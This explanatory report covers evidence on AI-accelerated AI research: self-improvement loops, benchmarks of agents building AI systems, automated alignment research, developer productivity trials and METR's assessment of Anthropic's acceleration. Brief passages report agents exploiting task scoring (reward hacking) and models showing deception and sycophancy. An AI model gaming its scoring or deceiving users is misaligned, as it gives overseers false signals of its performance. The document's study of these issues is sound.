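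The gains were real and extended to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. But most of them came by step 47. On the optimization contests, the steps up to that point added 177 points and the later steps added 77. On the other three tests, the change after step 47 was within the margin of error.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, in which the improved agent from step 47 did the rewriting. The hand-built agent did the same job from the same starting point. Each made three runs of 50 steps, with average final scores of 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the hand-built one. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the hand-built agent, but three runs are too few to tell whether that was luck. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that enough runs to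 settle it would cost too much. The improved agent had scored higher on all four unseen tests, so it was better at research tasks but not measurably better at improving a research agent.

A loop can also change the model itself. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter language model. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different changes to the data and training methods, and another agent used their results to plan the next round. The model's score on a public leaderboard of reasoning puzzles rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and then 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the AI-trained model ranked eighth of about 4,000.

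The last two rounds added half as much as the first two, which implies that each round's gain was about 0.7 times the previous one. But the published scores have only two decimals, and rounding alone would allow any ratio from about 0.45 to 1. The agents also consulted the leaderboard between rounds, so it was not an unseen test, and Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once. People had written the training software, the original training recipe and the rules for the planning agent. Every round started again from that recipe and carried over only the lessons from earlier rounds. The 30-billion-parameter model did none of the research, so improving it could not speed up the next round.

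In the third round, the agents found changes that raised their internal score from 0.84 to 0.93 but barely changed their leaderboard score. They concluded that the internal score had become misleading and stopped trying to maximize it. Without the leaderboard, they might have spent the remaining rounds on changes that made no real improvement.

Gains shrank faster in two other loops. ECG-RSI, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng include in their audit, improved on outside benchmarks by 13.07 points in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. The ratio of each gain to the previous one was therefore 0.23, then 0.13. *The Trinity* (2026), which describes a loop for agents that work with several kinds of data, reports a rise from 42.1 to 64.1 on unseen benchmarks over four rounds, with 15.6 of those 22 points coming in the first. A constant ratio of about 0.3 would produce this pattern,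 and at that ratio the loop would have less than half a point left to gain. The paper concludes that the loop sustains improvement, which is true of these four rounds, but the results do not suggest compounding.

An improver can keep getting better even as its gains shrink. A score capped at 100 leaves less room for gains as it rises, and a loop fixes the easiest faults first, so even a much better improver may add fewer points than its predecessor. MetaRSI's positive swap test is therefore compatible with loops whose gains fade, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the improver gets better.

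Most of these loops also left the underlying language model unchanged, and better software can improve a given model's performance only up to a point. When Srikanth and colleagues put the stronger Claude Fable 5 into their starting agent and their final agent, the two scored about the same on the Kaggle competitions. The rewrites had apparently made up for weaknesses that the newer model did not have. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar loop inside a company, in which the model M2.7 revised its own programming software for 100 rounds without human help and scored 30% higher on in-house tests. That overall figure does not show whether the gains grew or shrank from round to round.

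### Building whole systems and their tests

For a self-improvement loop to go further, AI systems would have to build the models and infrastructure as well as the software around them. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six tasks. Agents had to train a small language model from scratch, prepare another for reinforcement learning, and train a coding agent. They also had to write the software that runs a large model, build the tools around a coding agent, and manage a cluster of chips that serves 28 models. They started from minimal code, had no internet access, and were given 4 to 12 hours per task. The benchmark scored each result against an established human-built system on the same hardware, with the human-built system's result set to 1.

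Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.25 across the six tasks, with a median of 1.11. The other ten combinations of model and software averaged 0.60. Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system on five tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth, training the coding agent. Much of its lead came from preparing a model for reinforcement learning, where it scored 0.319 against 0.175.

The human baseline in this comparison was an existing system or published recipe, not a team of engineers working on the same problem for 12 hours. Some recipes were poorly suited to the short runs. In the first task, for example, the human recipe reduced the learning rate to zero over the last 1.3% of training. Opus 5.5 reduced it over the last 40% and got a better model with half the computing power. A skilled engineer would probably have adjusted the recipe too.

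Zhou and colleagues scored the submissions largely on hidden data, so the results held on unseen material. But people had fixed the tasks, hardware, starting models and measures of success. Each agent built each system once, and no system went on to build another, so the benchmark has no ratio of successive gains. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are smaller than real recursive self-improvement would require. The results are good evidence that one model can do every main stage of the work at small scale, which makes it less likely that a loop would stall because AI cannot do an essential stage at all.

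AI systems that improve AI without human help would also need to write their own tests. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to design a cheap test that ranks models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trying out its questions. The researchers showed it only some of the benchmark results.

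The best agent-made test ordered about 75% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. No test could have exceeded 91%, because the 14 benchmarks rank some models differently. A simple sample of public questions, with quotas set by people, scored 68%. When the researchers compared tests on the same models, only four of the eight agent-made tests that ran to completion beat that sample. The test with the best pairwise agreement overall fell only slightly on the hidden benchmarks, from 76% to 74%. But different agents made the tests that came closest to the visible scores and to the hidden ones.

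Each agent designed one test in one attempt, so this experiment has no rounds to compare either. People chose the benchmarks that defined a right answer. The task would be harder in a self-improvement loop, because successive versions of one system usually differ less than models from different companies. If a loop's own test often scores the worse version higher, some of the changes it keeps will make the system worse, and the ratio of successive gains will fall even if the agents have good ideas.

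### AI agents as alignment researchers

The same methods can make models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour each time and tried to improve its scores on three to five safety tests. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

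For all ten problems, the leading method also helped on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked in models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests at once mattered because methods that agents tuned to a single test did not carry over to others.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed ideas for seven of the problems, and the best agent method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to write down a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. But separate runs that started from the human ideas did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents need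 little guidance on problems that already have good tests.

A self-improvement loop would pose a harder problem, since each model would have to help align a successor more capable than itself. Anthropic tested a mild case of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 approaches. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated safety audit covering the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

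This is encouraging but limited evidence that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind the stronger model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than a third of the seven points that Cunningham and colleagues equate with a tripling of software efficiency. Sonnet 5 also chose its methods using the same kind of audit that the researchers used to report the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a new frontier model normally goes through.

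Lermen argued that automation would speed up safety work less than capabilities work because capabilities work has clear scores. These experiments weaken that argument for known failures that can also be scored, but not for failures that nobody has yet turned into a test, including ones that first appear in more capable models. An agent has no score to optimize for those failures, and several recent models did no better than chance on Anthropic's TASTE test, in which they had to judge safety proposals without a score.

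Slow feedback is a further obstacle. Training runs took half an hour, so the agents could try about 150 methods on each problem. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on its own for two days, five agents each running one trial at a time could complete only five trials in the same 48 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore expect that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. By Amdahl's law, if AI instantly did 80% of capabilities research but only 40% of safety research, capabilities research would go five times as fast and safety research only 1.7 times as fast.

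Some safety gains may come from capabilities work. The AIDE² loop selected agents only for their research scores, yet the rate at which agents exploited the scoring on a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32%. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce such exploits, because doing so makes a research agent more useful as well as safer. They have less reason to look for rare failures that do not affect the product, which are also the hardest to score. Forecasters should therefore expect automation to help safety research substantially but unevenly, and less than it helps capabilities research.

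### An experiment that could detect compounding

A convincing experiment would have each generation of an AI system do the research on the next. An agent would improve both its own software and the training of its underlying model, and the resulting system would repeat the process, continuing for five generations. Every generation would get the same chips, money and time. People could repair broken machines but would record each intervention, because a growing need for human help would mean the process was not sustaining itself.

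Outside researchers would write the final tests and keep them secret, so that no generation could use them to choose its changes. The tests should measure how much computing power a system needs to reach a fixed result. Each halving of that amount then counts as an equal step, and no top score limits later gains.

Two comparisons would separate compounding from other causes of progress. In the first, the original agent would do all the research for five rounds on the same budget, to show how much progress a fixed improver makes. In the second, a swap test, the agent from each of the five generations would try to improve the same ten starting systems. At the price of the Darwin Gödel Machine, about $22,000 a run, these 50 runs would cost $1.1 million. That estimate covers only changes to agent software, and training larger models would cost far more. The researchers would also have to repeat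 the main five-generation run several times to rule out luck.

The evidence for a compounding loop would be strong if the gains grew from round to round, for example from 1 halving to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, while the original agent's gains shrank. In the swap tests, each generation would also have to improve the common starting systems more than the previous generation did. If most of the repeated runs showed these results, luck and an easy starting point would both be unlikely explanations.

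The clearest evidence against compounding would be later generations that score much higher on research tasks but improve the common starting systems no more than the original agent does. If later generations did improve the starting systems more, but the gains in the main run still shrank from 1 halving to 0.6 and then 0.36, the loop would be recursive and useful, but its total gains would be approaching a limit. Either result would apply only to the models tested. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.80 on Singularity-Bench and its successor averaged 1.25, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment as new models appeared.

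## Measured and self-reported productivity gains

Most of the loops in those experiments ran with little human help, but researchers inside AI companies still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. The present pace of self-improvement therefore depends on how much faster AI makes people. Estimates of that speedup differ greatly depending on whether people are timed at work or asked how much faster they are.

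### METR's developer trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. For each of the 246 real tasks they brought, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

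METR examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the size of the projects and the developers' experience with the tools, and the result held up across its analyses. However, the tools were weak by today's standards, and the developers knew their code unusually well. The slowdown is now out of date, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters because most later estimates of uplift depend on similar self-assessments.

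METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2 times, and the new ones took 4% less, an uplift of about 1.04 times. Both intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

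METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 100 hours to 69, an uplift of 1.45. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a drop from 70 hours to 63, an uplift of 1.11.

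METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so their recorded hours were an unreliable measure of how long the tasks took. Some problems lowered the estimate, but another could have made it overstate the benefit of AI. Some developers chose tasks that suited AI, and time saved on those may be worth less than time saved on the work they would otherwise have done.

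No newer trial has replaced this one. In December 2026 METR's home page still featured the early-2025 trial and showed no later developer trial. Trials of this kind get more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to pay for the hours that people spend working without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried a cheaper method. A language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time-savings factor ranged from 1.5 for one person to 13 for another. These estimates cover only tasks that the staff chose to do with Claude Code, so the uplift on their whole jobs was probably smaller.

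### What staff report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

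Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

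In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. Staff estimates of coding uplift from around that time were lower, at about 1.25 times. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, published in April, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's best unreleased model estimated an average gain of around 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

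| Date | Respondents at Anthropic | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| February 2026 | 16 staff members, using Opus 4.6 | 2 times |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, using Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Users of Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Users of the best unreleased model | About 12 times |

Exaggeration alone cannot explain so steep a rise, unless staff now exaggerate far more than they did a year ago. But the questions and respondents changed between polls, so the figures are not directly comparable. The March poll had the most careful wording, as it covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question. The October figure came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's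 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as a gain for the whole company.

METR had already criticized the February survey in May 2026. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and Anthropic had used the answers mainly to argue that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that there were only 16 answers and that the lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey began by telling staff that it would help rule out a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities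 "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. One never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

These flaws would make AI look less capable than it is, whereas overconfidence makes it look more useful than it is. METR agreed with Anthropic that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but based that conclusion on outside evidence rather than the survey. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. The March poll had a larger sample but still relied on people's judgment of their own productivity.

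The 2025 trial can be used to correct the self-reported figures crudely. Developers in the trial believed tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the March figure by 1.5 gives an uplift of 2.7, and dividing the October figure gives 8. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, and it could easily have grown now that staff delegate whole tasks and no longer have a recent memory of doing them by hand.

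### From one task to the whole company

Even a perfectly accurate measurement of task speed needs two conversions before it says anything about AI progress. Suppose AI makes 40% of a researcher's work four times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. By Amdahl's law, the job takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of the original time:

uplift = 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43

If labor and experiment compute combine in the Cobb-Douglas form and labor counts for one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, then with the same chips:

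speed of progress = 1.43^(1/3) ≈ 1.13

A fourfold gain on a large part of the job thus speeds up progress by 13%. For progress to go 1.7 times as fast, effective labor has to rise by a factor of 1.7^3, or about 4.9. By Amdahl's law, AI must then speed up at least 80% of the job, because a researcher who still does a quarter of the work at the old speed can work at most four times as fast overall.

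Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code becomes faster to write, researchers may write more of it in place of other work, for example by running an extra experiment instead of arguing about its likely result. If coding and other work also combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, a fourfold speed-up on 40% of the job multiplies overall productivity by 4^0.4, or 1.74, instead of the 1.43 given by Amdahl's law, and progress goes 1.20 times as fast.

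Kwa applies this version to Anthropic's report that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. He also notes that if code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, researchers could at most have doubled their code output, no matter how fast the AI was. The eightfold rise suggests that the proportions are flexible, as long as the extra code is useful.

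In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Allowing for wordier code, and for AI helping less with the most critical parts, lowers Kwa's estimate from 2.83 to about 2. But he also assumed that AI doesn't help with the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI speeds that half up by 1.3 times, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. His central guess is around 2.5.

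The weight given to labor matters even more. Kwa uses a rough figure of 0.55 from Greenblatt, well above one third.

| Weight of labor | Progress at an uplift of 1.43 | At an uplift of 4 | At an uplift of 12 | Uplift needed for 1.7 times the progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 1/2 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The true speed-up could be smaller than the table implies for several reasons. If labor replaces chips less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes, with a ρ of −0.2, the 4.9 in the first row becomes about 6. Anthropic also found that human review became a bottleneck once its engineers produced more code, so a company can have many staff members who work four times faster without moving four times faster overall. It can shift people to the bottleneck, but that takes time. The table also covers only progress on algorithms. If half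 of all progress comes from larger training runs, making algorithmic progress 1.13 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.06 times as fast.

Other omissions make the result too low. AI that picks better experiments effectively adds compute as well as labor. A survey of how much faster individuals work may also entirely miss the research that agents carry out alone.

The backward calculation also has a weakness, because it attributes the entire speedup to labor. If a company also had twice the experiment compute predicted by the old trend, the extra compute alone would speed up progress 1.59 times at a labor weight of one third. A labor uplift of only 1.2 would then be enough to bring the total speedup to 1.7.

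### Could a fourfold gain go unnoticed?

When Anthropic released the March figure, it said that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. It estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's post on the poll that an uplift of about five would be enough. He estimated that a true fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, but he did not believe the uplift was that large. He guessed it was about 1.55 and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

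Anthropic's figure of 40 is hard to defend as an estimate about labor. It implies a labor weight of only 0.19, so a company whose researchers all worked 40 times faster would progress only twice as fast. The figure makes more sense if the staff's answers do not strictly measure labor uplift, and a reported 40 corresponds to a much smaller real uplift. Greenblatt allowed for this reading and asked Anthropic to explain what it meant.

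In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd accepted that AI was making researchers more productive but thought the gain was probably too small to explain the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic still did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

A real fourfold productivity gain could have gone unnoticed in the spring. With a labor weight of one third, it would make progress 1.6 times as fast. If the best models normally gain about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three months at the faster pace would add only about two extra points, and one unusually good or bad model can hide a difference of that size. The effect would also be delayed, because researchers who become faster in March improve models that are finished months later.

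Neither explanation holds for a whole year, and by the autumn the faster progress had appeared. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which would require an average uplift of 2.6 to 4.9 over the year if experiment compute kept to its earlier trend. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 is below that range, though it may have been right for April. The fourfold figure is within the range, so it fits better than its critics expected.

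The doubled pace is still not confirmed, because METR had already seen the staff surveys when it judged how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR describes the surveys and interviews as consistent with a doubled pace but "challenging to interpret", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The October polls imply a stronger prediction than the March poll. If a twelvefold uplift is real and lasts, progress on algorithms should run at 2.3 to 3.9 times the old pace, and the effect should be visible in the models of 2027.

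### A trial that would settle it

A convincing trial would randomly assign some research teams inside an AI company to work without AI for three months, with the same computing power as the other teams. Participation would be compulsory, so researchers could not opt out or withhold tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Outside researchers would then measure how much each team had reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. This would measure progress directly, without relying on self-reports or estimates of how much labor contributes to progress.

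Smaller effects take more teams to detect. If similar teams typically differ in output by a factor of 1.65 for reasons unrelated to AI, the company would need about 24 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold gain in progress. Detecting a 1.13-fold gain would take about 260 per group, which is probably more teams than any AI company has. The teams could not share their discoveries until the end of the trial, as in a trial of compute budgets.

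The more AI raises productivity, the more work a company would lose by running the trial. If AI makes teams four times as productive, 24 teams without it would lose as much work in three months as 18 of them normally produce, while the company is racing its competitors. Many employees would hate working without AI. One developer in METR's second trial compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A company might also fear the result. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress because of AI as a threshold for greater concern, and a clean trial result above a factor of two would be much harder to dispute than a Slack poll.

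When a company has a new internal model, it could get part of the answer far more easily by giving teams access in random order over a few weeks. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the trial would measure only the gain over the previous model. METR also suggests asking people what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them. In METR's survey, the median worker said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI, but the question was hypothetical and most of the benefit of faster work goes to employers, so METR would ask them too.

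## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies keep records that can help answer the same question without a trial, such as the scores of every model they have trained, the computing power they used and the work they gave to agents. Outsiders seldom see these records, but in the autumn of 2026 METR finished an eleven-week study of Anthropic's records and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

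### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. thezvi quotes a list of what METR saw, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records that credit advances to particular employees.

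The interviews for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left out especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to hand over data in a few cases. Anthropic also redacted the public version, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can follow only part of the reasoning.

METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at that point. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Most of the project's staff came to share the main judgment, but some disagreement remained,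 according to METR's text as reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical procedure estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from all the scores, so the index can keep rising after models have mastered the easy benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

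Anthropic has given a figure for the old trend. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.7, a line through eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. That line includes some models from after October 2025, so it is only roughly METR's baseline, but it shows the size of the change:

new rate ≈ 1.9 × 13.6 ≈ 25.8 points a year

At the old rate, gaining 25.8 points would have taken 1.9 years, which is what METR means by two years of progress in one. This comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If points are easier to gain near the top, some of the acceleration comes from how the index is built, and if they are harder to gain there, the true acceleration is larger.

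Cunningham and colleagues estimate that seven points on Epoch AI's scale correspond to a tripling of software efficiency. If Anthropic's points are worth the same, the extra 12.2 points a year amount to making models nearly seven times more efficient, on top of what the old trend would have delivered. Such a large gain in one year is a reason to look closely at how METR got the 1.9.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in one version of the analysis. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of models, dates and methods.

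### Choices that change the figure

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. If the recent pace were still 25.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 would put the earlier pace at 18.4 points rather than 13.6. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its progress before October 2025 was faster than it looked and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals a poor comparison and leave the estimate at 1.9.

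Evaluators could find out which explanation is right by giving a fresh set of tests to old and new models from several companies. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, only its older models should do better on the fresh tests than the index predicts. If its rivals tune their models to benchmarks, both old and new Anthropic models should do better relative to the rivals' models than the index predicts.

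Anthropic's own estimates also rose as it trained newer models. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its system card for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. The Indian Express reports that METR knew these as Models 2, 3 and 4, and that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

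The results from released models alone could reflect one jump and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, a lead of about five months. Opus 4.7, a weaker model that came out later, was only one point above the line, within the normal scatter. A year at the old pace plus one jump of 5.8 points adds up to 19.4 points, and a line fitted to that year would show an acceleration of about 1.4. The remaining six points would need another cause, and the three unreleased models make a single jump hard to believe, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can test those models.

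A fair comparison that includes unreleased models has to date every model the same way, because companies usually release a model some time after its training ends. Suppose an analyst dated the old models by their release and the new ones by the end of training, and the usual delay was two months. With consistent dates, the 25.8 points would have taken 14 months instead of 12, and the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

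The choice of baseline could make the figure too high or too low. METR suspects that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. For the industry, however, METR's baseline was a fast period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, one month after the baseline begins. Today's progress would look even faster if it were compared with the years before April 2024.

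All of this concerns tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*. In its own tests in November, METR also found that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. This limitation matters less for a self-improvement loop than for the wider economy, because much of the work of training a better model is well specified. But it matters a good deal if the bottleneck for companies is choosing what to work on. METR adds that its estimate could also be too low, because growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world capabilities.

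The evidence is therefore good for some acceleration but only fair for a doubling. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the 1.4 and 1.9 figures would put the central estimate at perhaps 1.6 or 1.7. METR settled on two after seeing much more evidence than it could publish, which is a reason not to go far below two.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR reached its figure of 80% mainly by judgment, after ruling out other causes. Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but that growth would have had to speed up to explain an acceleration in progress, and METR is confident that this was not the cause. 80,000 Hours lists other possible causes, including a hiring spree, a store of new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but by its account none explains why it lasted.

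Epoch AI's finding weakens the argument from duration. The 2024 acceleration was almost as large as the one at Anthropic and lasted about two years. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning, at a time when AI tools gave researchers little help. A new training method can evidently speed up progress for longer than the single year METR studied. METR does think that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to October 2026, by which time it thinks AI's contribution had grown. METR also had data linking progress to particular staff and research areas, so it would have been hard for METR to miss a second breakthrough on that scale.

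A more awkward gap is that METR's published statement rules out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A large increase in experiment compute would have sped up progress even without better tools. METR looked at experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, so it presumably had some figures, but they are not public.

It is also unclear whether AI could have done so much. METR thought in advance that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research faces diminishing returns and much of the progress comes from larger training runs. If training compute and research each contributed half of the old 13.6 points a year, and compute still contributes 6.8, then research must now contribute 19 points, which is 2.8 times its old pace. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought research to about 2.4 times its old pace.

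With labor weighted between one third and 0.55, as before, that requires an uplift of 5 to 15. The lower range of 2.6 to 4.9 applies only if all progress comes from research. In October, staff reported a twelvefold uplift, which drops to eightfold after correction. Both figures fall between 5 and 15, but the poll behind them was weak evidence. If the true uplift was nearer 3, then either AI's share was well below 80% or AI helps in ways that labor uplift doesn't measure, such as choosing experiments that waste less compute.

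AI's share still seems more likely than not to be above half, because AI use inside the company grew enormously over the same months and no other explanation has comparable support. The 80% figure should carry little weight, since METR itself calls it substantially uncertain.

METR considered limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no sign that any of them would stop progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. The finding also applies to a company that keeps adding chips, so it does not show that progress would continue with a fixed stock of them, as in a software intelligence explosion.

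A self-reinforcing loop should also keep speeding up after its pace first doubles. METR noticed hints that some growth rates had recently risen again, but the estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are no evidence of this, since each used a different set of models and all three lie within METR's interval. Another year of scores would be a much better test. Another 26-point gain by Anthropic's models would suggest a higher but steady pace, while a 40-point gain would give the forecaster who expects a runaway loop a strong case.

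### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, but about equal when Anthropic published these figures. An engineer still decides what most of this code is for, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much of the research Claude directs.

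Some of the code was for work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to that job for four years, so it would be wrong to count all four as time saved.

To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had taken a detour, for example while looking for the cause of a crashing training run. They showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the human's step or the model's was better. It chose Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

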